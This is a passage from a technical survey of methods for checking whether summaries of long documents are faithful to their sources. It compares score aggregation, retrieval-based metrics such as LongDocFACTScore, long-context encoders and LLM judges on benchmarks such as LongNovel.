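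| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 4,407 | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.739 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 2,008 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| QMSum (meetings) | 1,139 | 0.371 | 0.482 | 0.476 | 0.522 | 0.532 |
| MultiNews (groups of news articles) | 669 | 0.448 | 0.502 | 0.466 | 0.532 | 0.494 |
| Average | | 0.548 | 0.603 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.632 |

InFusE has the best average, but all the methods are close to guessing on three of the five collections. The differences between them are also uncertain. ChemSumm, QMSum and MultiNews have only 90 summaries each, so a ROC AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of at least ±0.12. Zhang and colleagues reported that some of the improvements were statistically significant, but their test compared 100 overlapping samples of the same summaries, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

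Splitting the summary sentences helped most on the two collections of scientific papers, whose sentences contain a lot of information. It hurt on MultiNews, where summaries copy more from their sources and a single source sentence is often enough.

The method in the "averaged chunks" column splits the source into chunks that fit the entailment model and averages their scores. A chemistry paper fills about nine chunks of 512 tokens. If one chunk fully supports a claim and the other eight don't mention it, the average is 0.11, which may explain why the method gave scores near zero to most faithful sentences. Zhang and colleagues call the method "FullDoc" and treat it as reading the whole document, but its poor results are better evidence against averaging chunk scores than against reading a document whole.

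### Maximum, minimum or mean

A claim needs support from only one place in the source, so the natural choice is to take the maximum score over the source's pieces. Taking the minimum would require every piece to support every claim. But a summary is consistent only if all its claims are, which suggests taking the minimum over its sentences.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested the three rules for the source on eight collections of long summaries. They used two checkers, GPT-4o and a later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, and averaged over the summary sentences in each case. Three of the collections had no sections or separate documents to split at, so the choice of rule made no difference there. On the other five, the average balanced accuracy was:

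| Checker | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck | 51.7% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 55.5% | 61.0% |

The maximum clearly beats the mean, although much of its lead with MiniCheck comes from one collection of 40 summaries of medical papers. Without that collection, the maximum leads by 2.5 points with MiniCheck and 4.0 with GPT-4o. Over all eight collections, MiniCheck also did better when the pieces followed document or section boundaries (63.3%) than with its usual fixed-size chunks (59.6%), which can start halfway through an argument.

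GPT-4o was slightly more accurate still when it received all the text at once, but its accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points when Wan and colleagues reordered the documents. They therefore recommended checking each document separately and taking the maximum score, which does not depend on the documents' order.

The evidence is less consistent on how to combine scores across summary sentences. Laban and colleagues took each summary sentence's maximum score over the source, then got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% by averaging these scores and 68.8% by taking their minimum. On the same benchmark, Schuster and colleagues used SeNtLI's second stage and found the minimum 0.2 points better than the mean. Most summaries in the benchmark have three sentences or fewer, and the choice matters much more for long summaries.

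### False matches add up

Taking the maximum gives an unsupported claim many chances to pass. Suppose, as an illustration, that an entailment model wrongly finds support in 0.5% of unrelated sentence pairs, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match among $n$ source sentences is

$$1 - 0.995^{n}$$

With 20 source sentences, the chance that at least one is wrongly judged to support an invented claim is 9.5%. With 500 it is 92%, although the model is just as accurate on each sentence. This could be one reason why SummaC performed worse on sources of more than 200 tokens in *TRUE*, even though it is designed to split sources into small pieces.

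Real errors are not independent. A sentence about gardening is unlikely to match a claim about tram passengers, and the model may make the same error on ten sentences about trams. The true chance is therefore probably lower than 92%, but it should still rise with the number of related sentences. A stricter threshold can compensate for this, but it would also reject many genuine matches, because keeping the chance of a false match at 9.5% with 500 sentences would require cutting the error rate per pair from 0.5% to 0.02%.

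Larger chunks reduce the number of comparisons. If the 500 sentences average 20 words each, they fill 20 chunks of 500 words. The chance of a false match would then fall back to 9.5% if the error rate per comparison stayed the same. That error rate would probably rise, though, because a larger chunk contains more names and numbers that could resemble those in the claim.

### Evidence in two places

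When a claim depends on two distant sentences, neither supports it alone. In the transport report example, no single page implies that trams overtook buses, so the maximum score is low however good the entailment model is. MiniCheck is trained to combine sentences, but it can only do so when they are in the same chunk.

Such claims seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues estimated that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the collection, draw on more than one source sentence. At least half of these draw on sentences too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window. A window of at least 15 sentences is needed for 64% of them in GovReport and 71% in ChemSumm. These estimates come from counting shared words, so they may include source sentences that the claim doesn't need.

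Benchmarks can hide this problem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets in *MiniCheck* do not require a checker to combine widely separated evidence. Schuster and colleagues noticed little trouble in their tests, where most sentences made sense by themselves. SeNtLI and InFusE can join distant sentences, but only if each one scores well enough alone to be selected. The sentence with the bus figure might not, because it gives no information about trams on its own.

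Isolated sentences can also mislead. "He resigned in May" supports different claims depending on who "he" is. If a report states a result on page 3 and retracts it on page 50, a metric based only on the strongest support will give a high score to a summary that repeats the result. SeNtLI is partly protected against this because it also uses the strongest contradiction.

### One wrong verdict can fail a long summary

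Suppose that a faithful summary contains 80 separate facts, that a checker judges each one correctly 98% of the time, and that the summary passes only if all 80 do. Again as an illustration with independent errors, the chance that it passes is

$$0.98^{80} \approx 0.20$$

Four out of five faithful summaries would fail. For 90% of them to pass, the checker would have to be right about 99.87% of the time on each fact. If the checker scores three-sentence news summaries one sentence at a time, 98% accuracy per sentence is enough for 94% of the faithful ones to pass, which may be why taking the minimum did so little harm in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

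Splitting a summary into finer pieces makes the problem worse unless the checker becomes more accurate on each piece. Tang and colleagues split each claim into single facts, typically two to four, and required every fact to pass. Their best model's average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and GPT-4's rose by only 0.3 points, while the method needed two to four times as many checks.

Averaging avoids rejecting large numbers of faithful summaries but makes single errors very hard to detect. In the same illustration, a faithful summary has an average score of 0.98. Replacing one fact with a false one lowers this by about 0.012, which is less than the standard deviation caused by the checker's own mistakes (about 0.016), so no threshold can reliably separate the two summaries.

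A developer who needs one verdict for a long summary therefore has to choose between many false alarms and many missed errors. Showing a human reviewer the verdict on each fact is more practical. At 98% accuracy, a faithful summary of 80 facts would produce fewer than two false alarms on average, and the reviewer could check each one against the source.

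## Retrieving the relevant passages first

A metric that splits a long source still compares every claim with every piece, although most pieces have nothing to do with the claim. It takes less computation to search the source for the passages relevant to a claim and check the claim against only those. Any metric that can take in a few sentences can then handle a document of any length. However, the search may miss the evidence, causing the metric to reject a claim that the source supports.

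Biomedical articles in one common dataset have about 124 sentences and their summaries about 9, so SummaC would need about 1,116 comparisons per article. A metric that retrieves three passages for each summary sentence needs about 27. SeNtLI and InFusE also select sentences, but only after running the entailment model on every source sentence. Searching with embeddings avoids that step. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for each of the 133 article and summary sentences, and comparing two embeddings takes almost no time.

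### How LongDocFACTScore works

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, built a search of this kind around an existing metric. It works as follows:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences and compute an embedding for each.
2. For each summary sentence, measure its similarity to every source sentence. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.
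3. Keep the $K$ most similar source sentences.
4. Add the $w$ sentences before and after each one, which gives $K$ short snippets.
5. Score the summary sentence against each snippet and keep the highest score.
6. Average these scores over the summary.

If $s_j$ is one of the $N$ summary sentences, $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$ is the $k$-th snippet retrieved for it, and $M$ is the metric, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le k \le K} M\big(s_j,\, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\big)$$

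This rule is the same as SummaC's, but it takes the maximum over a few retrieved snippets instead of every source sentence. Bishop and colleagues set $K$ to 3 and $w$ to 1. For $M$ they used BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet. Scoring 15 biomedical summaries took 8 seconds, compared with 134 seconds when they used every source sentence.

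Step 5 still scores each snippet separately, so the claim that trams overtook buses would fail even if the search found both sets of figures.

### Agreement with human labels

To test LongDocFACTScore, Bishop and colleagues created LongSciVerify, a set of 90 summaries of biomedical and physics-heavy scientific articles. Three annotators with relevant training judged three sentences from each summary. The researchers then compared the metric's ranking of the summaries with the annotators' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. LongDocFACTScore reached 0.61 on both halves of the set, so it agreed with the annotators on about 80% of pairs. BARTScore without the search, which cut off the end of each article, reached 0.39 and 0.49.

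Most of that gain came from covering the whole article one sentence at a time, and the search mainly makes this fast. On the two halves together, tau was 0.44 for plain BARTScore, 0.575 with every source sentence and 0.61 with three snippets. The slightly lower tau with every sentence would fit the idea that false matches add up, but with 90 summaries the difference could easily be chance.

The labels also favour the method. Instead of reading the articles, the annotators saw only two snippets for each summary sentence, which Bishop and colleagues had chosen by embedding similarity. If the search missed the evidence for a true sentence, the annotators would mark the sentence as unsupported, the metric would give it a low score, and the score would match the label. LongSciVerify therefore can't be used to measure how often the search fails.

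Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, ran LongDocFACTScore and several other checkers on a wider range of data. LongEval is the most useful comparison, because it also uses biomedical articles but its annotators had the whole article. The first three columns below show Kendall's tau and the last two show ROC AUC:

| Checker | LongSciVerify, biomedical | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval | DiverSumm | Canadian legal opinions |
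| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| InFusE | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

LongDocFACTScore comes first on both halves of LongSciVerify and last on LongEval. LongEval has only 40 summaries, so a tau there has a margin of error of about 0.2, but the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck leads by more than that. The search may not be the main cause of the poor LongEval result, since BARTScore is an old metric and a better one might do well with the same snippets.

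*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) reports similar results for InFusE on UniSumEval, a set of summaries written mostly by large language models. InFusE had a ROC AUC of 0.53, close to guessing, while GPT-4o and Gemini reached about 0.70. AlignScore, which checks every chunk of the source, scored only 0.57. The older entailment-style models did badly on these newer summaries whether or not they retrieved relevant passages first.

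### The 2025 stress test

In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues used LongDocFACTScore's search to test how stable six metrics are on long documents. The test covered 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers to computer science questions, each based on several papers. The sources average about 6,100, 10,800 and 14,700 tokens, respectively.

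GPT-4o then reworded every summary in seven ways that were supposed to leave its meaning alone, following a test that Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had run on shorter documents. The metrics were BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and UniEval, which turns a model's answer to a yes-or-no question into a score. These are the average scores on the legal judgments:

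| Rewording | BARTScore | SummaC (original) | SummaC (trained) | AlignScore | MiniCheck | UniEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
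| More concise | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Equivalent negation | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely change, except under negation. Scores from AlignScore and the trained version of SummaC fall a good deal when GPT-4o paraphrases the summary. BARTScore loses more than half its value when a few words are replaced with synonyms, which makes sense because it is based on the probability of the exact wording.

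On the stories and the computer science answers, no rewording except negation moved any average score by more than 0.07. These averages overstate the metrics' stability. AlignScore's average on the stories started at only 0.18, so it had little room to fall, and averages hide changes that cancel out when some summaries' scores rise and others fall. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, the legal texts were still the least stable and the computer science answers the most stable.

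Adding a source sentence raises the score mostly through averaging. The legal summaries average 4.2 sentences, so if one more sentence scores a perfect 1, the original SummaC's average should rise from 0.38 to (4.2 × 0.38 + 1)/5.2 = 0.50. The observed figure was 0.48. The metric correctly scores the added sentence as supported, but this means anyone can raise a bad summary's score the same way. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, adding random source sentences to an inconsistent summary often raised its score as much as correcting the error did.

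### Did the negations keep the meaning?

Negation had by far the largest effect. MiniCheck's and UniEval's scores fell by about half on the legal texts, and UniEval's fell from 0.68 to 0.32 on the stories and from 0.73 to 0.32 on the computer science answers. Many of the rewritten statements don't seem to be logically equivalent to the originals, although Mujahid and colleagues interpret the drops as a failure to handle equivalent statements.

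Mujahid and colleagues checked the rewordings by running an entailment model on each new sentence, with the original summary as the premise. The model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the dataset, but at most about 5% of the sentences from any other type of rewording. They argue that negation can be spread over several sentences, so one sentence can look contradictory while the whole summary keeps its meaning.

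Their printed example doesn't support this. The original says that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, but the reworded version says they do not. The original also lists reliable performance across different flows as an unsolved problem, while the reworded version says that ensuring *unreliable* performance "remains solved". A metric should give these reworded sentences lower scores.

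The size of the drop also fits this explanation. On the legal texts, the entailment model flagged 56% of the negated sentences. If all of these were false and MiniCheck gave them zero, its average would fall from 0.84 to about 0.37. It actually fell to 0.40. This is only a rough check, because the entailment model may misread negation. Still, much of what looks like the worst failure in the study may be two metrics correctly giving false sentences low scores.

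Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation, even when the meaning stayed the same. In one example, a sentence about an author who "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day becomes one about an author who did not realize that it was not on that day. Their documents were short, so this weakness doesn't depend on length or on retrieval.

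### Wider snippets

Mujahid and colleagues also varied the number of neighbouring sentences around each retrieved sentence. These are the average scores of the original summaries:

| Metric | Legal, w = 0 | Legal, w = 1 | Legal, w = 2 | Stories, w = 0 | Stories, w = 2 | Computer science, w = 0 | Computer science, w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
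| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SummaC (original) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SummaC (trained) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

AlignScore improves most on the legal texts, where an argument often runs over several sentences. SummaC improves little there, probably because it still compares sentences one pair at a time. With a wider snippet, it can choose from more sentences but can't combine them.

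The study has no human labels, so these gains don't show that the metrics became more accurate. A metric that gave every summary a 1 would look best. Adding text provides more genuine support for true claims but also more accidental matches for false ones, and running the same test on summaries with known errors would show which effect is larger. Bishop and colleagues did have labels and found almost no difference, with a tau of 0.605 with no neighbours, 0.610 with one on each side and 0.595 with two. But they used BARTScore, whose scores hardly change with the window in the stress test either.

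MiniCheck's scores are a stronger hint that the search misses evidence. MiniCheck can accept about 32,000 tokens, and it apparently received whole documents in the rewording tests. Its average score there for the same unaltered summaries was 0.84 on the legal texts, compared with 0.60 with the widest snippets, and 0.56 on the stories, compared with 0.19. People wrote these summaries, so most of the claims are presumably true, and an average of 0.19 suggests a great many false alarms. Without labels, though, some of the difference could again be due to accidental matches.

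### Why general claims are hard to search for

Suppose the transport report describes twelve tram lines, each in its own section. The claim "Line 4 gained passengers" closely resembles a sentence in one section, and the search will probably find it. "Most tram lines gained passengers" resembles a sentence in every section, and confirming that claim requires at least seven of them, so a search that returns three snippets can't supply enough evidence. Returning all twelve wouldn't help LongDocFACTScore either, because it scores each snippet alone.

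Mujahid and colleagues tried to capture this with a measure they call information density, the average similarity between a claim and all $n$ sentences of the source:

$$\text{Sim}(s_j, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}_i^{D}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the embedding of the claim and $\mathbf{e}_i^{D}$ is the embedding of source sentence $i$. The value is low for a specific claim that resembles a few sentences and high for a general claim that compresses much of the document. Such general claims may be hubs, which are points in an embedding space that lie close to many others without clearly matching any one of them.

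Scores fell as density rose on the legal texts and, less sharply, on the stories. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most steeply, the two versions of SummaC declined gradually, and MiniCheck and UniEval were fairly stable.

I would expect this pattern if evidence for general claims is scattered, but the measure doesn't establish that.

A sentence full of standard legal phrases will resemble much of a judgment even if all the evidence for that sentence is in one paragraph. General claims may also be wrong more often than specific ones, in which case lower scores would be correct.

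The pattern reversed on the computer science answers, where several metrics, especially MiniCheck and UniEval, gave higher scores to denser claims. Mujahid and colleagues suggest this is because each answer draws on several papers. A claim such as "neural networks need large amounts of training data" may resemble many sentences because many papers state it, and any one of those sentences is enough to support it.

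Repetition doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues blamed it for poor results on groups of news articles, where a method that selects a fixed number of sentences can select only copies of the same fact. This is harmless if checking the claim requires only that fact, but if it requires two different facts, the method can select copies of one and miss the other.

### Reading the retrieved passages together

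One remedy is to give all the retrieved passages to a model at once. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this with hospital records. It splits a summary of a patient's stay into short statements and the patient's notes into short facts. For each statement, it searches the facts by meaning and by shared words, and a second model reranks the results. An LLM judge then reads the selected facts together, with the date and type of the note each came from, and labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

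In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the retrieved notes, the intubation was for a procedure and staff removed the tube shortly afterwards, so the judge rejected the statement. Dates and surrounding facts make a sequence of events easier to follow than a single best snippet would.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, each labelled by three clinicians. It agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because a combined verdict contains fewer mistakes than a single clinician's labels. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Selecting statements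 with a "not supported" vote lowers agreement by itself, but the labels are still least certain for the errors that a checker most needs to catch.

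## Reading the whole document at once

A checker that reads the whole source doesn't need to choose relevant passages in advance. It can connect the bus figures on page 6 with the tram figures on page 41, or detect that page 50 retracts a result from page 3. An example from *LongNovel* shows what a checker can miss when the source is split. The narrator of a Chinese fantasy novel, identified only as "I", kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. A man named Su Qin appears several chapters later, and an incorrect summary attributes the kneeling to him. The grave passage matches the summary except for the name Su Qin, and it contains no other name that would contradict it.

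Most documents now also fit within a model's input limit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, 26 of them on inputs of 128,000 tokens and 11 on 200,000. But a model can accept a long input without using it well. When asked about people and details that the documents didn't mention, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time at 32,000 tokens, while every model tested at 200,000 did so more than 10% of the time. These models were answering questions, not checking claims, but a checker also has to notice when something is missing from a document.

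Researchers can process a whole document at once by either extending a small, fast model to take longer inputs or giving everything to an LLM judge.

### Extending a small encoder

An encoder is a language model that labels text instead of writing it. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends an encoder's input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model reads the source, question and answer as a single input and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported.

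The encoder represents the distance between two words by rotating the numbers that stand for them, some quickly and some slowly. In an input of more than 8,000 tokens, the slow rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. The first step is therefore to slow them down further by a factor $s$:

$$\theta' = \frac{\theta}{s}$$

If $s$ is 4, two words 32,000 tokens apart get the slow-rotation angle that words 8,000 tokens apart had before.

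The encoder then needs practice on long texts. The standard exercise hides some words and has the model predict them, but neighbouring words usually give the answer away. After this training, the encoder largely ignored clues more than 1,000 tokens away. Liu, He and colleagues instead hid words in the second half of a text that also appeared in the first half, so that the model had to look back. They also added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the original model:

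$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the original value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The new encoder could reliably use clues up to about 2,000 tokens away but still did poorly beyond 4,000. So it can process a 32,000-token contract but may not connect a clause near the start with an exception near the end.

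Liu, He and colleagues tested the extended encoder on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote the answers, and the researchers had errors inserted into half. The extended encoder had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50. An encoder limited to 8,000 tokens, which truncated 95% of the inputs, had a recall of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.10. The extended encoder's scores imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

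The paper attributes the short encoder's poor recall to evidence outside its window, but this can't be the full explanation. A checker should flag any claim it finds no support for, so cutting off the source should mostly cause false alarms. The short encoder instead passed nearly everything, as if it accepted any claim that didn't conflict with the text it could see. A short-window checker that flagged every claim the visible text didn't support would raise more false alarms, and the gap in recall might be much smaller.

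The longer window also hurts performance on short documents. On a standard set with sources of at most 2,632 tokens, the extended encoder's F1 for individual tokens was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for an existing 8,000-token detector. For whole answers, the gap was only two points.

The main advantage is speed. The encoder takes 11 milliseconds to process 8,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds to process 24,000, which is fast enough to check an answer before the user sees it. Stopping at the 16th of its 22 layers cuts the time for 24,000 tokens to 47 milliseconds and keeps 97% of the F1 score.

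### How LongNovel tests LLM judges

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, has 600 test summaries of Chinese and English fiction. Their sources are about 16,000 tokens long for 200 summaries, 32,000 for another 200, 64,000 for 100 and 100,000 for the last 100. Half of the summaries at each length contain errors. The researchers built the set as follows:

1. They joined consecutive chapters until the text reached the target length. People had already written a summary of each chapter.
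2. They joined the chapter summaries and had Gemini 3 Pro compress them to between 900 and 1,500 words, with more words for longer sources. This gave them consistent summaries.
3. To insert errors, they had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite human summaries with eight prompts, one for each type of error. The types include wrong names, wrong numbers, false causes and events in the wrong order.
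4. To collect natural errors, they had GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o write summaries of their own. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rated these, and Gemini 3 Flash read both ratings and decided the label.

Two researchers then checked 204 of the test summaries, with an agreement of 0.902. They saw a consistent and an inconsistent summary side by side, so errors were much easier for them to find than for a judge that sees one summary at a time. Many of the labels from step 4, which supplied 42 of the 100 summaries at 100,000 tokens, may be based only on other language models' judgments.

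Each judge reads the source and then the summary, and gives a score from 0 to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as "consistent". With plain prompting, the balanced accuracies were:

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
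| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |

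The paper concludes that performance falls as the source gets longer. Most of the judges did worse on longer sources, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is newer than the other two DeepSeek models, did better. GPT-5.2-chat's drop at 100,000 tokens could be chance, since its 95% interval there runs from 0.65 to 0.82. The columns also differ in summary length, which increases with source length, and in the share of inconsistent summaries that came from deliberate rewriting, which falls from 61% at 32,000 tokens to 40% at 100,000.

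The judges also fail in different ways. Between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.588 to 0.517 because the share of consistent summaries it passed dropped from 98% to 70%, even though the share of inconsistent summaries it caught rose from 20% to 33%. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 passed 98% of the consistent summaries but caught only 36% of the inconsistent ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 84% and caught 82%.

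Performance also depends on the type of error. GPT-5.2-chat's explanations correctly identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the events in the wrong order. A single sentence is often enough to reveal a wrong number, while checking the order of events means comparing passages that may be chapters apart. Access to the whole text is supposed to help with such comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will make them correctly.

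Checking a number can also require reading the whole document. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion after another 70,000 have left for a different war. DeepSeek-V4 gave full marks to a summary in which he sends 70,000 against the rebels.

### Missing verdicts counted as wrong verdicts

Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on the two longest sets because it failed to give valid scores, not because it judged badly. Guessing would give about 0.5, but *LongNovel* counts a reply without a valid score as a wrong answer. The researchers read the failed replies and found that Llama had either repeated itself endlessly or written a new summary instead of judging the old one.

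If a judge gives a verdict in a share $v$ of cases, and a share $a$ of those verdicts is right for each class of summary, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = v \times a$$

A judge that gives a verdict in only 60% of cases and is right in 80% of those would score 0.48, which looks slightly worse than guessing. The paper doesn't report $v$, the share of cases with a verdict, so we can't fully separate wrong verdicts from missing ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 98% of the consistent summaries at 100,000 tokens, so it failed to give a verdict on at most 2% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 66%, so it could have given no verdict on up to 34%. In one printed case at this length, it retold the plot under headings and gave no score.

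Counting missing verdicts as errors is reasonable when measuring how often a single call works. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses the same rule for prompts that exceed a judge's input limit and for refusals on safety grounds. For a developer, though, a missing verdict is much less dangerous than a wrong one, because software can detect a missing score and retry or switch to another judge, but it can't tell from the score alone that a verdict is wrong.

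### Reasoning, fine-tuning, retrieval and voting

*LongNovel* also tested four ways to improve on plain prompting:

| Method | Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | InternLM2.5-20B | 0.555 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| Step by step | GLM-4-9B | 0.520 | 0.445 | 0.470 | 0.510 |
| Step by step | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.418 | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
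| Step by step | Qwen3-8B | 0.537 | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.450 |
| Step by step | Qwen3-14B | 0.595 | 0.573 | 0.570 | 0.533 |
| Step by step | Qwen3-32B | 0.595 | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Step by step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.780 | 0.715 | 0.670 | 0.750 |
| Step by step | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.620 | 0.610 |
| Step by step | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.670 |
| Step by step | GPT-5.2-chat | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
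| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.715 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Retrieval | DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | not tested | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2-chat | not tested | not tested | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| Voting | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.785 | 0.745 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
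| Voting | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.820 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three of the four text lengths and hurt DeepSeek-V3 at all four. DeepSeek-V3 was already missing most errors in the longer texts, and reasoning made it more lenient. Reasoning had little effect on GPT-5.2-chat.

Fine-tuning gave by far the largest gains. It raised Qwen3-8B's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.480 to 0.760, although the training examples stopped at about 32,000 tokens. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because the same models and the same eight prompts produced both the training errors and the test errors. When the researchers left the deliberately rewritten summaries out of the training data, Qwen3-8B's score at 16,000 tokens fell from 0.773 to 0.577. At 100,000 tokens it still scored 0.710, so the gain there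 depends less on having seen that style of error. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to reports or contracts.

The retrieval system cuts the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, finds the matching part of the novel for each, and gives the judge a wide window of text around it. With a 100,000-token input, each call still contained about 59,000 tokens on average. If a piece fails, the judge checks it again against the full text. GPT-5.2-chat scored 0.750 with retrieval and 0.740 without it, a difference of one summary in a hundred. DeepSeek-V3 became useless with retrieval, passing only 8% of the consistent summaries, because every piece had to pass and its small errors added up.

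**Majority voting** didn't beat the best single judge on the longest sources. At 100,000 tokens, the first group in the table scored the same as DeepSeek-R1 alone. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed more than 60% of the inconsistent summaries at that length, and when both miss the same summary, they outvote Claude.

### Does it matter where the evidence is?

Language models often make better use of text at the start and end of a long input than of text in the middle. A judge with this weakness could pass or fail the same claim depending on which page supports it.

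In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a claim and a block of evidence that either supported or refuted it. They placed the evidence at one of eleven positions in filler text about llamas, with inputs ranging from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the very start or end.

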